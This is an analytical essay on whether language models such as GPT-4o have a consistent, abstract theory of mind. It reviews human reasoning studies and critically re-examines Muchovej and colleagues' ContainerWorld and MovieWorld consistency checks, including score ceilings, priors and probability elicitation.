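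These results count against consistency less than they seem to, because correctness and consistency are different. A child who predicts correctly and then says "I don't know" hasn't contradicted the prediction. A child would contradict herself if she predicted that a boy who wants his ball will go to the box where it is, then saw him go to the other box and explained this by saying that he wants his ball. By her own forward model, wanting the ball would have sent him to the box containing it, so her explanation fails the validity check. In the first experiment, 18 of the 168 open answers mentioned only what the twin wanted. Perner and colleagues compared the tasks by counting correct answers, which doesn't show how many of those 18 came from children who had made the conflicting prediction.

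Putko and Złotogórska came closer to testing this by asking 59 three- and four-year-olds to predict an action and then justify their prediction. They argue that when a prediction is wrong, the justification shows how the child understood the story. A child who says that Sally will look in the box "because the chocolate is there" is wrong about Sally, but the reason fits the prediction. They found that as children's language developed, they stopped giving this sort of justification and gave irrelevant ones for a time before they began to mention beliefs. During that time, children may make correct predictions that they can't connect to any mental state.

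### From cause to effect and back

Adults can put their reasons into words, so a mismatch in their answers is harder to blame on language. *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* (Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman, 2010) compared judgments of how likely an effect is, given its cause, with judgments of how likely a cause is, given its effect. Each question had two versions, one that left open whether other causes were present and one that ruled them out.

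Other causes should affect both predictions and diagnoses. Mara is more likely to go to the far cafe if she might also want a walk than if only the cake could take her there. But if she does go, the walk could also explain her trip, so the trip is weaker evidence that she likes the cake. Ruling out other causes should therefore lower predictions and raise diagnoses. The table gives the average ratings. The practitioners used a scale from 1 to 10, and the students used one from 0 to 100.

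| Participants and topic | Prediction, other causes possible | Prediction, other causes ruled out | Diagnosis, other causes possible | Diagnosis, other causes ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 265 mental health practitioners, a patient's symptoms | 6.9 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| 75 students, goals and actions | 59.2 | 58.8 | 54.7 | 83.3 |
| 63 students, causes passed from one thing to another | 74.7 | 75.8 | 69.3 | 93.9 |

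Diagnoses rose in all three experiments, but predictions hardly changed. Fernbach and colleagues suggest that people predict by imagining only how the cause they have just read about would produce the effect, while diagnosis makes them compare that cause with others. This is surprising if one expects mistakes mainly in the direction of reasoning that takes more work. The diagnoses also contained errors. If an effect has occurred and only one cause was possible, the probability of that cause should be close to 100, but the students reasoning about goals put it at 83.

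Neglecting other causes when predicting can make people only slightly inconsistent. Suppose again that Mara loves walking, which raises the predicted probability that she goes to the far cafe without a preference for its cake from 0.1 to 0.7. If the cake and the walk can each independently take her there, the probability with the preference should rise too, from 0.8 to about 0.93. Someone who neglects other causes leaves it at 0.8. With a prior of 0.3 for the preference, applying Bayes' rule to that person's predictions gives a 0.33 probability that Mara has the preference if she goes to the far cafe, while the correct diagnosis is 0.36. A person who predicts this way but diagnoses correctly would fail a strict Bayesian check by only 0.03, because the mistaken prediction is just one of the numbers in Bayes' rule.

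These experiments can't show how consistent any one person was, because the practitioners answered questions in one direction only and no student saw both the predictive and the diagnostic question about the same topic. An earlier study, summarised by Fernbach and colleagues, is the closest to a Bayesian check on people. The researchers asked participants how common various causes were, how strongly they produced their effects, and how strong the alternative causes were, then calculated what the participants' predictions and diagnoses should be. The diagnoses matched, but the predictions were too low. Fernbach and Darlow's *Causal Asymmetry in Inductive Judgments* sets out a model for this kind of comparison that derives judgments in both directions from a single causal network. One of their examples is a mother's drug addiction and her newborn baby's. Judging that link doesn't require inferring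 a belief or a desire, so the results bear on theory of mind only if people reason about minds as they do about other causes. The experiment on goals and actions suggests that they may.

### Why tests of theory of mind barely correlate

People's scores on different tests of theory of mind are, on the whole, only weakly correlated. One might expect stronger correlations if one theory lay behind all of a person's social reasoning. Warnell and Redcay (2019), in *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood*, gave a varied set of tests to preschoolers, school-aged children and adults, and found minimal correlations at every age. Montgomery, Tompkins and Feng (2024), in *The theory of mind construct in adulthood*, tested 207 adults, mostly of student age, and found associations that were statistically significant but mostly very weak.

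Scores on two popular theory-of-mind tests are only weakly correlated on average. In Strange Stories, people explain why a character said something that wasn't literally true, such as a joke or a lie. In Reading the Mind in the Eyes, they look at photographs of eyes and choose a word for what the person is feeling. *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* (Gernsbacher and Yergeau, 2019) reports an average correlation of 0.089 between the two tests across 27 samples.

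Unreliable tests could explain some of this low correlation. If two tests measured the same ability but each had a reliability of only 0.5, their scores would correlate at 0.5. For unreliability alone to lower the correlation to 0.089, the tests would have to be almost pure noise. More likely, they measure largely different things. Recognising an expression takes little planning or belief-tracking, and explaining a lie takes little skill at reading faces. Montgomery and colleagues found their strongest association between Strange Stories and a test of beliefs about beliefs, both of which involve taking another person's perspective.

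Still, a weak correlation across people is little evidence about whether each person is consistent. For example, nearly all adults know that subtraction undoes addition. If a researcher gave them easy problems of both kinds, their few errors would mostly be slips, and the two scores might not correlate at all. Warnell and Redcay's participants did vary widely on every test, so a lack of variation can't fully explain their result. But their tests did not pair a prediction with the matching inference, so they couldn't directly show whether the two agreed. The findings are better evidence against abstractness, since they suggest that people don't use one general skill for every social task. A person's high score on one test of theory of mind doesn't predict much about their other scores, and there is no obvious reason to expect a language model's score to predict more.

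### What to expect of a machine

Requiring perfect agreement between a model's predictions and inferences would be unfair, since adults who leave other causes out of their predictions would fail too. A fair test of whether a language model has the kind of theory of mind that people have would compare its consistency with people's on the same items, with the same wording and scoring. The items matter because consistency is easier in some situations than in others. With two cafes and no uncertainty about what Mara wants, most people might be almost perfectly consistent, and a model that scored well below them would have failed at something easy.

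None of the experiments above provides such a baseline. Muchovej and colleagues represent human predictions with a set of rules called HumanToM, but inverting a set of rules gives perfectly consistent inferences by construction, so it can't show how consistent people are. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models on the same tasks. In one of them, 67 people and several models played 150 rounds of a game in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer chooses whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as the people did. This is a useful benchmark for skill against an opponent, but neither group had to infer the mental state behind a move and then predict a move from it. SimpleToM, a set of short stories with questions about what a character knows and will do, also has a human baseline,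 but both questions ask for inferences from the situation, not from an action.

A suitable experiment would have each participant estimate probabilities in both directions, and would measure the participant's own priors. It should also repeat some questions, since a person's predictions and inferences can't be expected to agree more closely than their repeated answers to the same question. Each person should be scored separately. Averages over people have less random error than individual answers, which makes the fit look better in studies like Baker and colleagues', but averaging can also make consistent answers look inconsistent. For example, the observer who predicts 0.8 and 0.1 for Mara's trip and the one with the reversed predictions would, if strictly consistent, make inferences of 0.77 and 0.05, which average 0.41. But their predictions average 0.45 both with and without the preference,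 and inverting those averages gives the prior, 0.3.

Without a human baseline, a middling result is hard to interpret. A correlation of 0.5 between a model's inferences and the inversion of its predictions might be far below what people achieve on the same items, or about the same. A baseline would still leave some questions open, because a model could match people's overall score while being inconsistent on quite different items. Someone who wants to rely on a model's social judgments might also reasonably ask for more consistency than people manage.

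## Testing every combination of belief, desire and action in a small world

Muchovej and colleagues tested GPT-4o in two imaginary worlds, each small enough that they could ask about every possible situation. The answers gave them a complete forward model for each world, which they could use to calculate what GPT-4o should infer from any action if it were consistent.

Muchovej and colleagues ran the tests in November 2024 and have described them in several drafts and papers, none of which contains all the numbers. The earliest draft, *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives the wording of the prompts. A short version appeared in March 2025 in the workshop volume edited by Alon and colleagues. A full-length draft from 2025 gives percentages that the 2026 paper shows only in a bar chart.

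### Fruit in a room and films at a festival

In the first world, ContainerWorld, a man called John stands in the corner of a large room and wants a single piece of fruit. A closed box is within arm's reach, and a covered basket is in the opposite corner, about fifty steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. John can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each one holds. He may like apples, oranges or both (the researchers left out the case where he dislikes both). He goes to one container and takes a piece of fruit.

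In MovieWorld, Alex is at a foreign film festival and doesn't speak the local language well enough to hold a conversation. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or an "action-romance". Both last two hours, so Alex can't see the first and still be on time for the second. He has beliefs about the two films and likes at least one of the genres. Every situation in ContainerWorld has a counterpart here, with genres in place of fruit and a long wait in place of a long walk.

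Two containers, each with three possible contents, give nine combinations of contents. There are also nine combinations of beliefs about the contents, three sets of desires and two actions. The researchers wrote a prompt for every combination of these that each kind of question allows.

| What GPT-4o has to give | What the prompt tells it | Prompts in each world |
|---|---|---|
| The action | Beliefs, desires, real contents | 9 × 3 × 9 = 243 |
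| The beliefs | Desires, real contents, action | 3 × 9 × 2 = 54 |
| The desires | Beliefs, real contents, action | 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 |
| The beliefs and desires together | Real contents, action | 9 × 2 = 18 |

That makes 477 prompts in each world, or 954 in all.

The action prompts state the real contents of the containers even though John can't see them. His choice depends on what he thinks is there, so the real contents should not affect the prediction. Each of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires appears nine times, with different contents each time. John's beliefs are entirely right in one of the nine and at least partly wrong in the other eight, so most action prompts resemble the story about Sally and her chocolate.

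### One item in both directions

Suppose John likes apples and dislikes oranges. He believes that the box has oranges and the basket has apples, but it is the other way round. The action prompt describes this in a few plain sentences, and the model has to say which container John would take fruit from. Most people would say he would choose the basket.

GPT-4o has to answer in JSON, a standard data format, by filling in a labelled field with "box" or "basket". Its action prediction consists of the rescaled token probabilities of those two words.

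The prompt for the reverse direction keeps the same beliefs and contents but gives John's action instead of his desires. He goes to the basket and takes the fruit inside. The model infers his desires by filling in two fields, one for apples and one for oranges, with "likes" or "dislikes". The researchers read the probabilities in the same way, although they acknowledge that their method overestimates the probability of words that GPT-4o splits into two tokens, such as "dislikes".

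Finding out what the forward model implies about John's desires requires GPT-4o's predictions for all three sets of desires, with his beliefs and the contents held fixed. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

| What John likes | Predicted probability that he goes to the basket | Inferred probability after he does |
|---|---|---|
| Only apples | 0.95 | 0.95 / 1.20 ≈ 0.79 |
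| Only oranges | 0.05 | 0.05 / 1.20 ≈ 0.04 |
| Both | 0.20 | 0.20 / 1.20 ≈ 0.17 |

Here the prior is the same for every row, so it cancels out and each inferred probability is the prediction divided by the sum of all three predictions. The formula in the draft by Muchovej and colleagues has the same effect, because its prior term does not depend on the mental state. If GPT-4o made these predictions and inverted them, it would answer that John likes apples with probability 0.96 (0.79 + 0.17) and oranges with probability 0.21.

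The Bayesian check compares numbers like these with the ones GPT-4o gives when asked directly. The researchers calculate the correlation between the two sets of numbers across all prompts of one kind. A perfectly consistent model would score 1, while a score near 0 would mean that we could learn almost nothing about the model's inferences from its predictions.

For the validity check, the researchers put GPT-4o's inference into the action prompt. If the model had inferred that John likes only apples, it would pass, because it predicts that such a person will go to the basket. It would fail if it had inferred that he likes both fruits, because it predicts that someone who likes both goes to the basket only one time in five.

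Belief inferences work the same way, but each uses nine action predictions, one for every combination of beliefs John might have. A joint inference uses predictions for all 27 combinations of beliefs and desires.

GPT-4o answered each prompt in a separate query, so it had no access to its own predictions when making inferences and could not adjust the inferences to match. The researchers note that they could not test models that did not provide token probabilities, such as Claude 3.5.

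### Predictions that reflect the walk but not the wait

The researchers first compared GPT-4o's action predictions with HumanToM, their set of rules for how people predict actions. Under these rules, John crosses the room only if he thinks the basket has something he likes and the box doesn't. This is the case in 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires, so HumanToM predicts the box in 85% of the prompts. The researchers also made simpler sets of rules by removing beliefs, desires or costs from HumanToM. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4o agreed with each set of rules, as reported in the full-length 2025 draft.

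| Rules | What they take into account | ContainerWorld | MovieWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanToM | Beliefs, desires and costs | 87.24% | 60.08% |
| BeliefDesire | Beliefs and desires | 27.98% | 25.1% |
| DesireCost | Desires and costs | 65.84% | 48.97% |
| Cost | Costs | 74.07% | 45.27% |
| Belief | Beliefs | 0% | 0% |
| Desire | Desires | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o agreed most with HumanToM in both worlds, which Muchovej and colleagues take as a sign that its predictions may be coherent. But its 87% agreement in one world is not impressive on its own, because a program that always answered "box" would reach 85%. In MovieWorld, GPT-4o agreed with HumanToM only 60% of the time, while a program that always chose the earlier film would again reach 85%.

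The other rows allow a finer comparison, because each percentage corresponds to a whole number of the 243 prompts. The Cost rule always predicts the nearer option, so its score of 74.07% means that GPT-4o predicted the box in 180 prompts and the basket in 63. BeliefDesire ignores distance, so it ranks the containers equally when John thinks that both have fruit he likes, or that neither does. The researchers appear to have counted such ties as disagreements, which would also explain the two rows of zeros. If so, the scores for HumanToM, BeliefDesire and Cost determine how often GPT-4o predicted the basket, or the later film, in each kind of situation.

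| What the character believes | Prompts | GPT-4o predicts the basket | GPT-4o predicts the later film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the basket (or later film) is to his taste | 36 | 34 | 36 |
| Only the box (or earlier film) is to his taste | 36 | 2 | 11 |
| Both are, or neither is | 171 | 27 | 86 |

GPT-4o did well in ContainerWorld. When John believed that only one container had fruit he liked, GPT-4o predicted he would choose that container in 68 of 72 prompts, even though the stated contents usually differed from what he believed. When distance was his only reason to prefer a container, it predicted the box, the nearer container, 84% of the time. A program that always answered "box" would have missed all 36 cases where John should cross the room.

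In MovieWorld, GPT-4o still predicted that Alex would wait whenever only the later film suited his taste. But when the genres gave him no reason to prefer either film, it predicted in about half of cases that he would wait, as if a delay of an hour and a half made no difference to him. This fits Muchovej and colleagues' explanation for the lower agreement, that Alex now has to spend time instead of effort.

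Some of the predictions that Alex will wait are defensible, because the two worlds are not quite equivalent. John can take an apple from a container of mixed fruit and leave the oranges, but Alex can't watch only the romance in an action-romance. If he likes romances and dislikes action films, he might well skip an action-romance and wait for a pure romance. If he likes both genres, he might wait for a film that combines them. HumanToM predicts the earlier film in both cases. But with only 36 such prompts, this difference can explain at most 36 of the 86 predictions in the bottom row.

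The wording may also have affected the results. In the earliest draft, the prompts ask which container John *would* take fruit from, but which screening Alex *should* go to. A model could reasonably recommend that someone wait for a film without expecting him to wait.

### Comparing the two worlds

HumanToM treats the two worlds as identical, but a system with a different theory of mind might not resemble HumanToM in either. The researchers therefore also correlated GPT-4o's answers in ContainerWorld with its answers to the matching prompts in MovieWorld. They expected correlations close to 1 if GPT-4o used the same causal model in both worlds. These figures are the same in the full-length draft and the 2026 paper.

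| Answers | Correlation between the worlds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Action predictions | .48 | .41 to .56 |
| Belief inferences | .78 | .68 to .85 |
| Desire inferences | .18 | .09 to .27 |
| Joint inferences | .39 | .20 to .57 |

The correlation for actions is what we would expect if the model made similar predictions when tastes determine the choice and different ones when only the cost does. Desire inferences are much less alike. Their correlation is .18, so GPT-4o's conclusions about which fruit John likes account for only about 3% of the variation in its conclusions about which films Alex likes, although the evidence is supposed to be the same.

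Belief inferences are the exception, and Muchovej and colleagues suggest that they may rest on something like an abstract representation. But the prompts for belief inferences state what is really in the containers or on at the festival. A model could also attribute matching beliefs to John and Alex by assuming that they know these facts, regardless of what either of them did.

Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's theory of mind, if it has one, isn't abstract. GPT-4o could still have a separate causal model for each world, in which case the actions it predicts should agree with the mental states it infers within each world.

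### The results of the consistency checks

GPT-4o scored below the maximum on both checks in both worlds. The validity scores in the table come from the full-length draft. The Bayesian correlations for MovieWorld come from the earliest draft, and Alon and colleagues' volume gives the same figures.

| Inference | Validity check, ContainerWorld | Validity check, MovieWorld | Bayesian check, ContainerWorld | Bayesian check, MovieWorld |
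|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 77.55% | 81.13% | Not positive | .03 |
| Desires | 57.6% | 83.45% | Not positive | .57 |
| Both together | 55.56% | 88.89% | Not positive | .13 |

None of the versions gives exact Bayesian correlations for ContainerWorld. The earliest draft and the workshop version report only that the inferences do not correlate positively with the inverted predictions. The chart's axis in the full-length draft runs from −0.3 to 0.1, so none of the correlations can be strong in either direction.

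In ContainerWorld, GPT-4o did well at predicting actions from mental states but badly at the reverse. It nearly always predicted that John would go where he expected to find fruit he liked. But when it was told where he went and had to infer what he liked, its answer implied the same action only 57.6% of the time. Arbitrary answers would pass about half the time, since there were only two actions to choose from. For joint inferences, GPT-4o passed on 10 of 18 prompts (55.56%).

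In MovieWorld, GPT-4o's predictions were much less like a person's than in ContainerWorld, but its inferences fitted them better. It passed the validity check on 16 of the 18 joint prompts, and its desire inferences correlated at .57 with the inversion of its predictions (95% confidence interval .49 to .63). An ordinary test that scored the model against human answers would have rated it higher in ContainerWorld, where it was less consistent.

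The correlation of .57 for desires also fits poorly with the researchers' conclusion, in every version that reports results, that GPT-4o's action predictions are "unrelated" to its mental-state inferences. That description is fair for the belief inferences in MovieWorld, where the correlation of .03 is indistinguishable from zero. But for desires, the inverted predictions account for about a third of the variation in the direct answers. In the technical notes to the earliest draft, the researchers call this a moderate correlation and an exception to the general result. It is much weaker than they expect from a single causal model, but it would be hard to explain if the predictions and inferences were unrelated.

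They interpreted the validity check results differently in later versions, although the scores did not change. In the workshop version, they describe "striking agreement" in MovieWorld, where the scores were 81.1%, 83.5% and 88.9%. In the full-length draft and the 2026 paper, they count those scores as failures. They argue that the check is so lenient that a consistent model should pass it almost every time, since many different mental states would lead to the same action.

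That argument is reasonable for a model that answers without error. John's case is simple, and anyone who predicts that a man will walk to the apples he likes should be able to work backwards from the walk. But the validity scores don't distinguish a model with no connection between the two directions from one that has a connection but often makes mistakes. Failing on 2 of 18 joint prompts in MovieWorld is much weaker evidence against a single causal model than failing on 8 of 18 in ContainerWorld.

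### One model from 2024

Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacks two of their three defining features of theory of mind, abstractness and consistency, and that its social skills must come from something else. In their one-page abstract in the proceedings of the 2025 Cognitive Science Society conference, they make a claim only about GPT-4o. In the 2026 paper, they say that the work should "cast serious doubt" on the prospect of theory of mind in language models generally.

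All of the evidence comes from one model, the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in May 2024, and the researchers acknowledge this limitation. They chose it because people regarded it as the most advanced widely available model at the time. They expect other models to perform similarly because, they argue, language models struggle to recover causal models from statistical regularities. They cite *Evaluating the world model implicit in a generative model* (Vafa et al., 2024) in support. But they allow that larger models with more training data might develop a theory of mind, or might keep getting better at social tasks without one.

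GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones are far more capable. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication on a newer model, so it is unknown whether current models would pass. Better results on other social tasks would not answer this question, since GPT-4o predicted John's actions well but still failed to infer his desires. The researchers have put their code and data online and plan to turn the method into an open-source test.

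Repeating the study would take only 954 prompts, but token probabilities are a poor guide for most leading models, which now reason before they answer. Researchers could instead estimate the probabilities by asking each prompt 100 times and counting the answers, which would take 95,400 queries, or by asking the model to state them, which would take 954.

A replication could also measure the model's priors instead of treating every mental state as equally likely. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) does this for questions unrelated to theory of mind, such as which of two novelists a conversation is about. Separate copies of a model supply the probability of each novelist before and after a piece of evidence, and the probability of that evidence given each novelist. Under Bayes' rule, if the evidence is twice as likely given one novelist as given the other, the ratio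 of the first novelist's probability to the second's should double. The score is the correlation between the changes Bayes' rule requires and those the model makes. For John, this would mean asking how likely he is to prefer apples before the model learns where he went.

For John and his fruit, asking the questions in separate conversations is a better test than asking them all in one. A capable reasoning model that could see its earlier predictions could apply Bayes' rule to them, and its answers would then be consistent whether or not it normally uses its predictions to infer what people want. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which tests how well language models do Bayesian inference, tries both arrangements and treats agreement within a single conversation as the weaker requirement.

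## What the consistency scores can and cannot show

Muchovej and colleagues expected a consistent model to pass the validity check almost every time, because many different mental states would lead John to the same container. That is true when the model has to infer both his beliefs and his desires. But when the prompt gives his beliefs and asks only for his desires, even a perfect reasoner may have no answer that passes.

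### The highest possible validity score

Even a perfectly consistent reasoner can fail the check. Suppose it predicts actions by the HumanToM rules, under which John goes to the basket only if he thinks it alone has fruit he likes. Suppose also that John believes both containers hold apples, and he walks fifty steps to the basket. If he likes apples, the rules predict that he goes to the box, which is closer. If he likes only oranges, he expects neither container to have fruit he likes, and the rules still predict that he goes to the box. No set of desires explains the walk, so any answer the reasoner gives will fail.

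The best possible score can be calculated by counting the cases that have an explanation. John goes to the basket in 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires. In all 4, he likes only one fruit, thinks the box holds only the other, and thinks the basket holds the one he likes, either alone or mixed with the other.

A desire prompt gives one of nine combinations of beliefs and one of two actions, which makes 18 cases. The real contents don't matter under these rules. Going to the box can always be explained, because someone who likes both fruits would always go there. Going to the basket can be explained for only four of the nine combinations of beliefs. A belief prompt gives one of three sets of desires and one of two actions, and five of these six cases can be explained. The exception is when John likes both fruits and goes to the basket.

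| Inference | Cases with an explanation | Highest possible score | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desires | 13 of 18 | 72% | 57.6% |
| Beliefs | 5 of 6 | 83% | 77.55% |
| Both together | 2 of 2 | 100% | 55.56% |

A reasoner that ignored the action would score 50%, because each situation appears in the prompts twice, once with each action, and the same answer can predict only one of the two actions.

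GPT-4o's belief inferences scored much closer to the ceiling than to 50%, so they must have taken John's action into account. Its joint inferences passed on 10 of 18 prompts, where a perfect score was possible and we would expect 9 passes if it had ignored the action. This is the clearest failure in the validity results, but it is also based on the fewest prompts, and those 18 differ only in the action and in what the containers really hold.

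Missing information in the prompts probably doesn't explain GPT-4o's joint score. The example joint prompt in Muchovej and colleagues' earliest draft leaves out John's action, and if the real prompts had left it out too, GPT-4o could only have guessed. But the printed MovieWorld example has the same omission, and GPT-4o passed 16 of the 18 joint prompts in MovieWorld. Guessing would do that well less than one time in a thousand, so the omission is probably just an error in the figure.

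### Ceilings for GPT-4o's own forward model

The ceilings in the table apply only to a reasoner that predicts actions as HumanToM does. GPT-4o scored 83.45% for desires in MovieWorld, above the 72% ceiling. This is possible because GPT-4o predicted that Alex would wait for the later film in 133 of 243 prompts, while HumanToM predicts it in only 36. Each extra prediction may supply an explanation for an action that HumanToM can't explain.

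In ContainerWorld, GPT-4o predicted 63 times that John would go to the basket. He goes there in 81 of the 162 desire prompts, one for each combination of beliefs and contents, and each of the 63 predictions can match only one of these prompts. GPT-4o's ceiling for desires was therefore at most (81 + 63) / 162, or 89%. A researcher could find the exact ceiling without new queries by checking, for each desire prompt, whether GPT-4o predicted the given action for any of the three sets of desires.

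Some answers also seem to have gone unscored. Each world has 54 belief prompts and 162 desire prompts, but no whole number out of 54 gives the reported 77.55% for beliefs, and none out of 162 gives the reported 57.6% for desires. The fractions that fit are 38 of 49 and 72 of 125. For MovieWorld, they are 43 of 53 for beliefs and either 116 of 139 or 121 of 145 for desires. One possible reason for the missing desire answers is that the answer form let GPT-4o say that John dislikes both fruits. Muchovej and colleagues never asked what such a person would do, so they had no prediction to check that answer against.

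If 37 desire prompts dropped out in ContainerWorld, the HumanToM ceiling for the rest could be from 64% to 94%, depending on which prompts are missing. A model that ignored the action could score from 35% to 65%, so GPT-4o's 57.6% may be better or worse than that. The belief result still holds, because with five prompts missing, the ceiling is between 82% and 92% and the score for ignoring the action is between 45% and 55%. The study's public data should show which prompts are missing.

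Actions without a good explanation also cause problems for the Bayesian check. Suppose John again believes that both containers hold apples and goes to the basket. A sensible forward model gives this action a tiny probability whatever he likes, perhaps 0.02 if he likes only apples and 0.01 for each of the other two sets of desires. With equal priors, Bayes' rule gives the three sets posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If the first prediction had also been 0.01, each posterior would be 0.33. A change of one percentage point in a prediction, which could easily be noise, changes the inferred probability that he likes only apples by 17 points. Under the HumanToM rules, 5 of the 18 desire cases involve such an action.

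### The missing priors

The Bayesian check also requires priors, and nobody measured GPT-4o's. In their earliest draft, Muchovej and colleagues give this formula for inferring desires (D) from beliefs (B), the real contents (S) and an action (A), where ∝ means "is proportional to":

P(D | B, S, A) ∝ P(A | B, D, S) × P(B, S)

The last term should be P(D | B, S), the probability of the desires given the beliefs and the contents. As printed, it is the same for every set of desires, which amounts to assuming that all three sets are equally likely.

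The 2026 paper gives a different formula, P(m | a, n) ∝ P(a, n | m) × P(m), where m is the mental state to infer and n stands for the other mental states. The formula is correct, but the forward model supplies only P(a | m, n), the probability of the action given all the mental states. To calculate P(a, n | m), a researcher also needs P(n | m), such as how likely someone who likes apples is to think that the box holds apples.

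Assuming equal priors can badly distort the correlation. Take the observer whose prior of 0.05 led it to about 0.30, instead of 0.77, after Mara's walk to the far cafe. Suppose its prior is so low because that cafe is known for durian cake, which few people like. The same observer then sees Mara cross the road to a cafe known for chocolate cake. It thinks 90% of people like chocolate cake, and that Mara would cross the road with probability 0.6 if she likes it and 0.4 if she doesn't.

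| Cake | Prior | Observer's answer | Answer expected with equal priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durian | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Chocolate | 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The observer is more confident about chocolate, but by the standard of a test that assumes equal priors, it should be more confident about durian. Over many such items, the correlation could be negative even though the observer follows Bayes' rule exactly.

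Unequal priors matter less for John's desires than for his beliefs, because apples and oranges are about equally popular, but a model may start by assuming that he probably knows what the containers hold. Suppose that John likes only apples, that the box holds apples and the basket oranges, and that he goes to the box. Seven of the nine combinations of beliefs would lead him there, so with equal priors each of the seven has a probability of 0.14. If the model instead gives a prior of 0.6 to his being right about both containers and 0.05 to each alternative, the probability that he is right is 0.67 after he goes to the box. That figure is high mainly because of the prior, since his action rules out only two combinations.

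An assumption like this could help explain an odd combination of results in MovieWorld. GPT-4o's belief inferences there passed the validity check 81% of the time but had a correlation of only .03 with the inversion of its predictions. We would expect similar results from a model that rules out beliefs that don't fit the action and then chooses among the rest using a prior the researchers didn't measure.

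Other researchers build such assumptions into the formula. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) infers a person's goals and beliefs from their actions using a prior for the goal and a separate term for how likely the initial belief is, given the true state of the world. Researchers can also ask the model for its priors. *BASIL* (2025), which studies how far models defer to users, applies Bayes' rule to a model's earlier answers and compares the results with the model's answers after seeing evidence.

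### How the question affects the numbers

Even with the right prior, the probabilities depend on how the researcher obtains them. GPT-4o filled in the field for apples before the one for oranges. Suppose it assigned equal probability to all three sets of desires. The overall probability that John likes oranges would be 2/3. But the correct probability for the oranges field would be 1/2 if GPT-4o had just written that he likes apples, and 1 if it had written that he dislikes them. Comparing either number with 2/3 would make a consistent model look inconsistent.

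Words that GPT-4o splits into two tokens, such as "dislikes", cause a different error. The probability of the whole word is the probability of "dis" multiplied by the probability of "likes" after "dis", so using only one of these usually overestimates it. Muchovej and colleagues doubt that this error affected their findings, because it applies to every task and both worlds. But the Bayesian check compares answers of "likes" or "dislikes" with answers of "box" or "basket", and an error that inflates only "dislikes" doesn't cancel out.

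The form can also leave out possible answers. The version printed in the earliest draft (which may be shortened) lists only "apples" and "oranges" as options for what John thinks is in a container, but he may think it holds both.

The choice between token probabilities and stated ones can matter more than any of this. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, whether a certain label applied to a short text, and separately whether it did not apply. The probabilities of "yes" to the two questions should add up to 1. The sums were off by an average of 0.293 when the researchers read the probabilities from the first token of the answer, and by 0.122 when the model stated them.

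The two methods also erred in opposite directions. The token probabilities for "yes" were too low overall, and in 196 of 480 pairs "no" was the more likely answer to both the statement and its negation. The stated probabilities were slightly too high. Mixing the two methods could therefore produce a disagreement unrelated to theory of mind.

Repeated sampling can also mislead when the answers share a conversation. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with each new answer following the earlier ones. The models' probabilities drifted at first, although the models had learned nothing new. A researcher who wants 100 answers should start a new conversation for each one.

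Reasoning before answering can make a model much more consistent. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tested models on a version of Twenty Questions about animals. It compared the probabilities a model gave to the animals after each answer with those implied by the model's own judgments of how likely each animal was to get a "yes". This is close to the Bayesian check, with animals in place of mental states. All five models departed substantially from Bayes' rule after a few questions when they answered without reasoning. The three that could reason did much better when they reasoned first, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

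GPT-4o answered Muchovej and colleagues' prompts without reasoning first. This is like asking a person to name John's desires at once, with no time to consider what he would have done if he had liked something else. Such a test can show whether a model's quick answers agree, but the model might still be able to invert its predictions if it could reason before answering.

### Whether language models follow Bayes' rule

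A model might also fail the Bayesian check because it handles all probabilities badly, not only those about minds. This was a serious possibility in 2024. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked four models, including GPT-4, about pairs of events such as rain and cold on a day in England. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as the probability of rain, plus the probability of cold without rain, minus the probability of rain or cold. The models' sums were often far from zero, in the same pattern as people's, though larger models did better.

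One explanation that Zhu and Griffiths consider is that people and models pull every estimate towards 0.5, as someone might if they had drawn only a few samples and didn't fully trust them. Suppose an observer reports 0.1 plus 0.8 times each probability it calculates. It would then predict that Mara goes to the far cafe with probability 0.74 instead of 0.8 if she prefers the cake, and 0.18 instead of 0.1 if she doesn't. With the prior still at 0.3, applying Bayes' rule to these predictions gives 0.64. But if asked directly, the observer calculates 0.77 and reports 0.72, so its answers disagree even though they all come from one model of Mara.

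A correlation can hide this sort of distortion. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* reports correlations of 0.48 to 0.74 for models from five families, with larger models scoring higher. The models' probabilities usually moved in the right direction, but on a log-odds scale (the logarithm of the odds) they moved less than half as far as Bayes' rule required. These were small models without chat training, the largest with about 15 billion parameters.

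Newer models do better, at least when they reason. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven of them with questions about hidden causes. In one, several newspapers report on whether a textile plant will close. Some newspapers are careful and some are careless, and the model has to judge which from their past reports. In separate conversations, Potash asked how likely the plant was to close, how likely one newspaper was to be careful, and how likely the plant was to close if that newspaper was careful or careless. The correct answers to the last three questions are 0.258, 0.114 and 0.374, and they determine the first:

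0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307

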